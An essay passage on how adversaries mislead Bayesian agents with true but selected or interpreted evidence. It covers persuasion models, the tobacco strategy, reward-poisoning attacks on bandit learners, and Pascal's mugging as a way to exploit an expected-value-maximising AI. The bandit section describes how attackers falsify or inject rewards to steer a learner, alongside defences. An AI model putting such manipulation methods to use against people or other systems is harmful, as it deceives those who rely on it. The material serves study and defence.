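*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) gives a simpler case. Someone is 99 per cent sure that a wall is red, and knows that a white wall under red light would look the same to her. If she counts "the wall is red" as her evidence when she looks, she will become certain that it is red, whatever its actual colour. If she counts only "the wall looks red", she stays at 99 per cent. Das argues that some respectable theories of evidence permit the first update, and that if they are right, an agent may do better to refuse free evidence. An adversary could exploit an agent who updates this way by shining a red light on a white wall to make her certain that it is red.

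### Senders who can hide their tests

The prosecutor's test works only because he cannot lie about the result. If he could, the judge would ignore his reports and acquit everyone, so being unable to lie gains him 60 convictions per 100 defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no form of communication with weaker commitment gives a sender a better outcome.

Some institutions come close to imposing this kind of honesty. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and they will willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. The prosecutor also has no reason to keep investigating after he gets a result, because a flag already secures a conviction and an unflagged defendant is certainly innocent.

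Many adversaries face no such rules. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who runs experiments in secret and can show only the results he likes. He cannot forge a result, but the agent doesn't know how many experiments he was able to run. A drug company that runs several trials and submits only some of them is in roughly this position. Arieli and Stewart prove that there is still an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by abandoning, in which the sender does as well as one who commits to full disclosure. This holds if he can always run at least one experiment and the agent can punish him with a response that, whatever the truth is, he likes no better than anything she does under full commitment. For example, a buyer can always punish a seller who only wants a sale by refusing to buy.

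In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. Under full commitment, the seller succeeds with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two-thirds. Suppose instead that he tests in secret and, after each test, has a 50 per cent chance of being able to run another. Every good product passes his test, and a bad one passes with probability 0.2. He runs the test as often as he can and shows the buyer one pass if he gets any.

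A bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the correct probability that the product is good after a reported pass is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75, compared with 0.83 if the pass is taken at face value. A buyer who understands this still adopts the product, and the seller again succeeds two-thirds of the time, so his secrecy gains him nothing. A committed seller could use a single test that passes a third of bad products, but this seller has to use a stricter test because the buyer discounts each pass for the tests she can't see.

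This proves only that the seller can do as well as under commitment. He will do so only if the buyer expects this particular test and would refuse if he showed her a weaker one. In this example, he also can no longer reach two-thirds if there is any chance that he could not run a test. The buyer must refuse when he shows her nothing, because otherwise he would stay silent whenever his product failed. He therefore also fails to sell the good products that he had no chance to test.

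### Senders and agents with different priors

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender and the agent start with the same probabilities. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016) drops this assumption. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. Because this relationship is linear, the politician could gain nothing from any test if they both started with the same probabilities.

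The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. He is already more enthusiastic than she thinks he should be, but she still gains from a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort drops to 1.5 if it is, and rises to 1.83 if it isn't. He thinks the second result has a probability of 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the test. She thinks it has a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. Alonso and Câmara show that when effort depends on an expectation in this way and the benefit has at least three possible values, a sender can gain for almost every pair of differing priors.

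The agent's posteriors are guaranteed to average to her prior only when the average is calculated with her own probabilities. If the sender's probabilities are more accurate, he can expect to shift her beliefs in a direction she does not foresee, and Good's theorem no longer guarantees that the evidence will actually help her on average. Suppose the judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows that the figure is 10 per cent. His usual test now flags 10 guilty people and about 39 innocent ones in every 100 defendants. The judge convicts everyone flagged and expects to be right 70 per cent of the time. She is actually right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone.

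Disagreement can also lead a sender to disclose more evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves, roughly, that when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's beliefs closer to his own prior, on average. A seller who sincerely thinks a buyer is too pessimistic therefore has a reason to show her more evidence.

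The prosecutor also has to know the judge's prior to choose the right share of innocent people to flag. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court has been convicting 40 per cent of defendants. That rate implies that 20 per cent of defendants are guilty if earlier prosecutors all sought as many convictions as possible, and 70 per cent if they all tried to avoid convictions. To get the most convictions he can guarantee, he assumes the lower figure and flags only a quarter of the innocent. If the true figure is 30 per cent, his ignorance of it reduces convictions from 60 to 47.5 per 100 defendants and raises the share of cases the judge decides correctly from 70 to 82.5 per cent.

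### Why silence gives bad news away

An agent can do much better against a sender who already has the facts and can only reveal or withhold them. Suppose a seller knows his product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can prove it. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would value each product at 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would prove their quality. The remaining products would then average 2, so a seller with a 3 would do the same. That would lower the average to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would too. Only a seller with a 1 gains nothing by revealing his quality, so buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has a 1.

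Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can be as vague as he likes but cannot say anything false. In every equilibrium in which the buyer responds sensibly to whatever he reports, he reveals everything that matters to her decision. Since he could always disclose everything, he withholds something only if her estimate is then at least as high as it would be with the full facts. Her estimate is therefore never too low. Because she understands his strategy, it also cannot be too high on average, so it is never too high. She assumes the worst about anything he leaves out, so he can do no better than tell her everything.

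This buyer gets full information, while the judge gets nothing of value, although neither the salesman nor the prosecutor can lie. Unlike the salesman, the prosecutor decides what to find out. He never learns which of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so he has nothing else to disclose and the judge can't hold his silence against him. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that tobacco companies can similarly limit the precision of the health studies they commission.

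Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to be able to check a salesman's claim that he has told her everything he knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose half of all products are good, and one test in five gives no answer. The seller proves quality when he can and otherwise says nothing. Out of 100 silent sellers, about 67 are hiding a bad result and 33 have no result, and half of those 33 have a good product. A buyer should therefore put the probability that a silent seller's product is good at one in six. This is much lower than the one in two for an untested product, but silence does not prove that the product is bad.

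A seller can also withhold findings when the buyer's attention is limited. Milgrom shows that if he has a hundred favourable and unfavourable findings and she can take in only ten, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the ten most favourable. She assumes that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten, so he doesn't fool her, though she learns less than she would from all hundred. A buyer who took the ten for a fair sample would greatly overrate the product.

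## Manipulating an agent with true but selected evidence

An adversary with enough honest results to choose from can manipulate an agent without lying or designing a clever test. Suppose a seller shows a buyer his ten best findings and she mistakes them for a fair sample. Her arithmetic may be correct, but she errs by updating on the findings without accounting for why she is seeing those and not others.

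### Twenty failures

Suppose a new treatment succeeds either 55 per cent or 45 per cent of the time, and an agent thinks the two rates equally likely. Someone who wants her to reject the treatment shows her the records of 20 patients, and it failed in every case. A failure has probability 0.45 at the better rate and 0.55 at the worse one, so each failure multiplies her odds on the better rate by 9/11. A success would multiply them by 11/9. After 20 failures and no successes, the odds are

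(9/11)²⁰ ≈ 0.018

and her probability for the better rate has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

If he picked out the failures, the correct figure depends on how many patients he treated and on his rule for choosing. Suppose she knows that he shows every failure and hides every success. She can then work out how many successes he is hiding:

| Patients treated | Successes hidden | Correct probability of the better rate |
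|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% |
| 30 | 10 | 12% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 88% |

Under another rule, he shows exactly 20 failures whenever he has that many. With 40 patients, he would have at least 20 failures about 32 per cent of the time at the better rate and 79 per cent at the worse one, so her probability should fall to about 29 per cent. With 200 patients, he would almost certainly have at least 20 at either rate, so her probability should stay at 50 per cent.

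Even a slight suspicion can protect her from such a lopsided sample. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that he treated 50 patients and hid the successes, and otherwise takes the 20 records for a complete set. Twenty failures out of 20 would happen only about once in 156,000 tries even at the worse rate, so she should become 94 per cent sure that he hid successes and 83 per cent sure of the better rate. A less greedy adversary would add ten successes to the 20 failures. A fair sample of 30 would look like that about 7 per cent of the time at the worse rate, so with the same suspicion she would be only 12 or 13 per cent sure of the better rate.

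### The tobacco strategy

In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six large American tobacco companies agreed to respond with their own science. They set up a research committee, which sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The industry also funded research and published it only when the results suited it. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the "Tobacco Strategy".

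The strategy's effect is hard to tell from the history, because smoking was already part of American culture and the industry gave politicians a lot of money. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) isolates the effect in a simulation where scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. Each scientist starts with a random probability that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it n times and share the results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Those who favour A use A, which produces no evidence about B.

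Policy makers run no experiments. They start out sceptical, with probabilities for B between 0 and 0.5, and update on the results of the k scientists they follow. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. He does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the trials in each study from 1 to 1,000, B's success rate from 51 to 70 per cent, and k from one scientist to all of them. They averaged over 1,000 runs, leaving out those in which the scientists failed to reach the truth, which were never more than a tenth of the total. Policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist. When there was one, the policy makers became nearly certain under many settings that A was better, while the scientists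 became nearly certain that B was.

### Study size, number of scientists and double counting

When B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the average ten-trial study has one more success than failures. But in about 26 per cent of such studies failures outnumber successes, on average by three. If 20 scientists are all testing B, the propagandist can expect about five of these misleading studies in each round, with roughly 16 more failures than successes between them. Each scientist a policy maker follows directly gives her, on average, one more success than failures, so she has to follow at least 16 of the 20 before her beliefs tend to move towards the truth.

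Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from double counting. When a scientist whom a policy maker follows produces a misleading study, the policy maker hears of it from both the scientist and the propagandist, and she updates twice. If she recognised the repeats, following nine of the 20 scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues defend double counting as realistic because repetition makes evidence more influential. When they removed double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policy makers who followed many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

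Adding scientists can make a policy maker's beliefs less accurate. If there are only ten scientists and she follows them all, the ten-trial studies pull her towards the truth on average. If there are ten more whom she doesn't follow, the propagandist still shows her their misleading studies, and she tends to move towards the falsehood. More scientists help her if she can follow all of them.

Small studies give the propagandist more to work with. Suppose the scientists can afford 100 trials of B in each round, which produce ten more successes than failures on average:

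| How the scientists divide 100 trials | Share of studies that mislead | Average surplus of failures in the misleading studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 study of 100 | 13% | 0.8 |
| 2 studies of 50 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 10 studies of 10 | 26% | 7.9 |
| 20 studies of 5 | 41% | 14.1 |
| 100 studies of 1 | 45% | 45 |

A policy maker who reads every study and also updates on the propagandist's selection moves towards the truth on average only if the last figure is below ten. Without a propagandist, how the trials are divided into studies would make no difference to her, because she would see the same 100 trials. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that funders should pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, except when B is only very slightly better than A. In that case, larger studies misled more often over the range they examined.

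A propagandist who pays for his own research should also split it into the smallest studies he can. If he ran 1,000 trials of B as a single study, he would almost certainly find that B is better and have nothing to publish. If he ran them as 1,000 one-trial studies, he could publish about 450 failures and leave out the successes. In this version of the model, extra scientists always help the policy makers, because the propagandist doesn't use their results. Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's studies is often the better strategy for him, since it costs less and is harder to detect.

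An adversary can also influence which true results get produced. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected researcher who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound, but it helped the industry draw attention away from cigarettes.

When the evidence the propagandist selects outweighs what policy makers hear from scientists, each extra round of scientific debate makes the policy makers' beliefs worse, so they do better if the scientists agree quickly. Earlier work on similar models found that slow agreement often helps scientists, because it stops them from settling too soon on a mistaken theory.

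A journalist who doesn't intend to mislead can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues simulated one who reports one study for each side in every round. Policy makers still approach the truth, because the studies that favour B tend to do so more strongly, but they learn more slowly. With ten-trial studies and a 55 per cent success rate, such a pair provides on average about a quarter as much evidence for B as two studies picked at random.

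The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model treat the propagandist's selection as a random sample, so it is generous to describe them, as the paper does, as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. Suppose one of them starts out 25 per cent confident that B is better than A, and the propagandist sends her five ten-trial studies of B with 17 successes and 33 failures in total. If she takes them at face value, her confidence drops to about 1 per cent. If she knows that 20 scientists tested B and that he forwards every study that favours A, she can infer that the other 15 studies did not. About ten of the 20 would have favoured A if B were worse, so her confidence should rise to about 84 per cent.

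Real policy makers seldom know how many studies exist, and the most effective propagandists have often been prestigious scientists. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might change how they update their beliefs to allow for filtered evidence, but warn that some seemingly reasonable ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

### Trust in silence

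People also make the policy makers' mistake in the laboratory. In theory, receivers should assume the worst about a sender who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

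The senders seem to have known this. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting. Senders can benefit from withholding even when receivers are only modestly trusting. If quality runs from 1 to 5 and buyers value a silent seller's product at 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 both gain by staying silent, and buyers overvalue their products by 1 on average. The finding about feedback suggests that people can learn to be suspicious if they soon discover what a silent sender was hiding, but a smoker who trusted the tobacco companies would have had to wait decades to find out.

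### Persuasion by interpretation

An adversary may be able to mislead an agent who has already seen all the data by offering her a new way to interpret it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. She starts by assuming that all the companies have the same unknown probability of success, θ, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, she should put the sixth company's chance of success at 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

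The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that interpretation the chance is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she adopts whichever interpretation makes the known record more probable. Under her original view, its probability is

∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

and under his it is

∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%

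so she accepts his story, even if her original view was correct. He has an advantage because he chose the break after seeing where the failures stopped. An investor who allowed for this would also consider breaks at other points. If she started 90 per cent sure that there was no break and divided the rest equally among the four places where one could fall, she would predict success with a probability of only 61 per cent.

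The need to fit the data limits how far a persuader can move her. Write h for the data, d for her existing interpretation and m for his. By Bayes' rule,

P(state given h, m) = P(h given state, m) × P(state) ÷ P(h given m)

The first factor on the right is at most 1, and she adopts m only if P(h given m) is at least P(h given d). Her new probability for any state therefore cannot exceed her prior for that state divided by P(h given d). Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if she will consider any interpretation, a persuader can bring her to any belief within this limit.

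For example, a client thinks that 20 per cent of actively managed funds are good, and that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones had high returns last year. He will invest in a fund if he thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. On his view, 35 per cent of all funds had high returns, and a fund that did is only 43 per cent likely to be good. If a broker tells him that only good funds have high returns, he rejects the story because it makes high returns at most 20 per cent likely, compared with 35 per cent on his own view. But if she tells him that all good funds and about 19 per cent of bad ones have high returns, the probability stays at 35 per cent and he accepts the story. His estimate then rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57 per cent, which is the highest she can achieve. If he thought only 10 per cent of funds were good, no story would persuade him to invest.

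The limit is loosest when the agent's own view explains the data badly. Even a true view often does so when the data are largely random. Any particular record also becomes less probable as it gets longer, so more data can help the persuader if the data are open to interpretation, but data with only one plausible reading restrict him. If the investor in the startup example were willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader could raise her prediction from 57 per cent to 99 per cent.

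Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily bring her closer to the truth. If one wants her estimate as high as possible and the other as low as possible, each has to offer a story that fits the record better than his rival's. The winning story makes the record look inevitable whatever the entrepreneur's ability, so she returns to her prior of 50 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a real example from January 2019, when one stock analyst used Amazon's recent share prices to recommend buying and another used them to recommend betting on a fall.

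*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) shows that choosing which true information to present is formally equivalent to choosing a model for interpreting public information. A persuader may not need to see the data first. Aina studies one who supplies interpretations before knowing what the receiver will observe.

### Poisoned rewards

All these adversaries have to work with real results. In the extreme case, an adversary can alter each result before the agent sees it, and computer scientists have worked out how much he then has to change. They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward from the one it chose. A simple learner called ε-greedy picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, apart from occasional random trials. Another, called UCB (for upper confidence bound), adds a bonus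 for arms it has rarely tried. After t rounds, it picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ × √(ln t ÷ N)

where N is the number of times it has tried the arm and σ measures the noise.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who intercepts a learner's rewards and wants it to keep choosing an inferior target arm. The attacker never changes the target's rewards. When the learner tries another arm, the attacker lowers the reported reward just enough to keep that arm's average a set margin below the target's. The learner then goes back to the target. Because the exploration bonus for a rarely tried arm grows very slowly, the learner seldom tries the others again, so the attacker seldom has to act.

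Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a UCB learner picks the other arms at most

(K − 1) × (2 + 9σ² ÷ Δ² × ln T)

times in T rounds, where Δ is the attacker's margin. With two arms and a margin equal to σ, that is at most 147 times in ten million rounds. The total amount by which he has to change the rewards also grows only with the logarithm of T. Inflating the target's rewards instead would cost far more, because he would have to do it in nearly every round. In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse of two arms 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack.

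The attack takes little effort because the learner decides which evidence to collect. Once it thinks an arm is bad, it mostly stops trying that arm, so it rarely gets results that could correct the mistake. The scientists in Weatherall and colleagues' model do the same when they give up on B, and a run of bad luck can be enough to make all of them give up on it.

Later work extends the result to other learners and weaker attackers. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) gives an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. Some algorithms don't assume that rewards follow a stable pattern, and can cope with an adversary who sets the rewards. But they do assume that the rewards they observe are real, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker who falsifies those rewards can steer these algorithms too.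 In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the attacker can't alter genuine feedback and can only add fake records with permissible values. The attack still succeeds, with fake records making up a share of the data that approaches zero as the run gets longer.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) restricts the adversary further. He can add fake records only before the learner starts, much as a seller might buy five-star reviews for a new product. If the target's true rewards are well above the lowest possible value, a number of fakes proportional to K × log T is enough. If they are close to the minimum, he can't make the rivals look much worse than the target, so he has to promote the target as well. The smallest successful attack then takes a number of fakes proportional to T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), and about two thirds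 of them inflate the target's rewards. This is many more fakes, but still a shrinking fraction of the rounds he controls as T grows.

There are also lower limits on how much an attacker must change the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that if he can change a reward by any amount, his total changes against UCB must grow at least as fast as √(log T), and describes an attack that nearly achieves this. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove that he needs total changes of order log T if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In the long run, UCB tries every arm at least log(t/2) times whatever rewards it receives, so he can't stop it from gathering some evidence about the arms other than his target.

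Rangi and colleagues also show that a learner can defend itself by checking some rewards through a channel the attacker can't alter. Over T rounds, it needs on average on the order of log T checks to do about as well as it would without an attack, however much the attacker changes the other rewards. But it must be able to keep checking for as long as necessary. If the number of checks is capped in advance and the cap grows more slowly than T, an attacker who can change rewards without limit can prevent a full recovery.

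## Small probabilities of huge payoffs: Pascal's mugging

The box seller gained nothing by saying that a box was full, because he would say that of any box. But a full box was worth only 10. If he could promise the buyer any amount, he would not need to make her more confident. He could find out how likely she thought he was to keep his word, then promise enough to make paying worthwhile even at that probability. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger uses this trick to persuade an expected-value maximiser to hand over its wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God, but the mugging needs only finite rewards.

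### The wallet and the five dollars

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double that amount the next day. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the amount. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100.

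The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, and he changes his question. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name his offer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would make the trade even. The mugger promises 10¹⁸, and Pascal's expected gain is

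10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

If his probability is accurate, he has made no mistake about the expected value. But the usual practical argument for maximising it, that results average out over a long run, does not apply to him. He would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ such muggings to have an even chance of at least one payout, which would take about 220 million years at one mugging a second.

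The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger threatens to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim gives him five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

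Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that used a formal version of Occam's razor called Solomonoff induction. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the prior probability for every extra bit in the program's length, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million. But a short program can produce a gigantic number, so the mugger can make his threat vastly bigger while making it only slightly more complicated.

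In a later post, *Pascal’s Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he says Bostrom's 10¹⁸ is too small to show the difficulty, because he would readily give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives might be complicated enough to dismiss, since a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to specify has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But to dismiss a promise of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) on the same grounds, the agent would have to think the hypothesis takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to write down, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

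### When a bigger promise works

If the agent thinks the mugger will keep his promise with probability p, and he wants something worth c to her, he has to promise her something worth more than c/p. This always works if she assigns the same p to every promise and there is no limit to how much she can value an outcome. Pascal puts the probability at 10⁻¹⁶, so he would be safe if he ignored probabilities that small. He would also be safe if his scale of value stopped at 10¹⁵, since no promise could then have an expected value above 0.1.

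He would also be safe if his probability fell fast enough as the promise grew. Suppose an agent gives a promise of one happy day a probability of 10⁻⁹. What a promise of X days is worth to her depends on how her probability changes with X:

| Probability of a promise of X | Worth if X = 10⁶ | Worth if X = 10¹⁸ | Worth if X = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ ÷ √X | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,000 |
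| 10⁻⁹ ÷ X | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ ÷ X² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻³³ |

In the first two rows, the mugger can get anything he wants by promising more. In the third row, promising more gains him nothing, and in the last row it makes him do worse.

Bayes' rule gives Pascal some reason to lower his probability that the mugger has magic powers when he hears the figure. Suppose a real magician would name the figure X with probability a, and a liar would name it with probability b. On hearing X, Pascal should multiply his odds that the mugger is a real magician by a/b. A liar has an obvious motive to name 10¹⁸, since Pascal has just told him how much it would take. If a liar is more than 100 times as likely as a real magician to name it, Pascal's probability falls below 10⁻¹⁸ and he should keep his wallet.

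This moderate suspicion is enough to defeat Bostrom's mugger, but not Yudkowsky's. Since b cannot exceed 1, the adjustment cannot reduce the odds by a factor of more than 1/a. A being with unlimited powers might well name 3↑↑↑↑3, which takes only a few symbols to write. If the agent thinks there is even a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that such a being would name it, the adjustment cuts her odds by at most a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, which makes practically no difference when the payoff is as large as 3↑↑↑↑3.

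*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends that Pascal keep his probability to himself until he hears the promise. It also argues that he couldn't have a minimum probability for every possible promise, because infinitely many such probabilities would add up to infinity. That argument works only if the promises are mutually exclusive. A being who can keep any promise makes them all true together, so a single probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can cover them all. Secrecy doesn't protect Pascal much, because a mugger who doesn't know the probability can promise far more than he needs to, and a larger promise is no harder to make.

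Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who gives a separate probability for each promise. For X days of bliss, he says

1 ÷ [10⁶ × (X + 1,000)]

so that no promise is ever worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise X days with probability 1/2ˣ. The mugger replies that whatever number of days he was going to promise, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. If Pascal thinks each of them as credible as the mugger, the factors of 2ˣ cancel and his expected gain is

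the sum, over every X from 1 upwards, of X ÷ [10⁶ × (X + 1,000)]

There are infinitely many terms and they approach a millionth, so their total is infinite. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10¹⁸ that the colleagues are serious, but an infinite total divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal can make the total finite by switching to a probability that falls exponentially with X. However, he was content with his first function until he heard about the colleagues, and the mugger can always invent another scheme. Pascal admits that his only reason for choosing the new function is that it lets him keep his wallet.

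### Penalties on claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson offered an independent reason for the probability to fall. If the fate of X people depends on one person's decision, only about one in X of them can be the person who decides. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should therefore put her chance of being that person at no more than about 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It puts the mugger in the third row of the table, where raising the promise gains him nothing.

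His 2013 post describes how an agent with such a penalty might behave. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and she refuses because she puts the chance that he can do it at one in a googolplex. He then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street scream, but she still refuses. She would need roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome her prior, and she receives only about a million bits a second through her eyes, so it will always be more likely that her neurons misfired and produced the experience by chance.

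A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The agent works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what people on Earth do now. She rejects the equations, and no experiment could change her mind. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the people in the Harry Potter books who have no magic.

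Less extreme claims don't cause this trouble. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a 1/X penalty would have us start out thinking it almost impossible that humanity could do anything about global warming, since billions or trillions of future people will feel the effects. But ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty of that size. Yudkowsky considers a far larger one, for a future containing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome. Looking around a room provides far more than that, if we take what we see at face value.

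Even the Muggle might pay once she has seen a hole open in the sky. Suppose the sight is a billion times as likely if the stranger is telling the truth as it is if he is lying. Her probability that he is truthful then rises from 1/X to 10⁹/X, and her expected gain rises from 1 life to a billion. She pays, although she is still practically certain that he is lying. The size of his promise cancels out, so her decision depends only on the strength of his evidence. The mugger, like other adversaries, therefore has to produce evidence that looks stronger than it is. If one swindler in a million could fake the hole, seeing it should multiply her odds by no more than a million, but she will overpay if she thinks fakes are rarer than that.

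A penalty of exactly 1/X is too weak even when the mugger has no evidence, because every promise is still worth one expected life, and the agent would gladly pay five dollars for that. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles. She offers a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives and is happy with the deal, because she thinks the smaller promise is 500 times as likely to be true and so is also worth one expected life.

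The haggling also weakens an argument in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* for making a promise's probability exactly inversely proportional to its size. The argument is that such an agent would give the same answer to a mugger who asked for $20 as to one who asked for a penny 2,000 times. But if she judges each request separately, every promise has the same expected gain, however small the promise. A mugger can therefore split one promise into 2,000 parts and offer her 2,000 times the expected gain for the same total price. If the probability falls like 1/X², where X is the size of the promise, splitting multiplies the expected gain by four million. To be safe from this, she has to consider all his requests together.

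Yudkowsky proposes combining the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, so that a promise starts out worth less than one expected life. He wants this partly because an agent, even when no mugger is involved, has to add up the consequences of an act under every hypothesis she has not ruled out. If infinitely many hypotheses each contribute one expected life, or if the contributions keep growing, the sum does not converge and the act has no expected value. He thinks the combined penalty should make the sum converge, but he describes the problem as wide open.

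Yudkowsky also doesn't think he would remain a sceptic if he saw the sky tear. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1 should suspect that the prior was wrong, rather than settle on 10⁻⁹⁰, because people with finite brains often get priors wrong. The mugger can reply that if Yudkowsky would take him seriously after seeing the sky tear, he can work backwards from that to a larger prior, and should pay now. Yudkowsky refuses to revise his prior unless the sky really tears. He admits that this would be inconsistent for an ideal reasoner, but it protects him from a mugger who can describe evidence and can't produce it.

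### Rewards for refusing

The traditional reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who reward only atheists. Perhaps there are likewise beings who would reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. If he gets a reward X with probability p₁ when he pays and p₀ when he refuses, he should pay only if

(p₁ − p₀) × X > c

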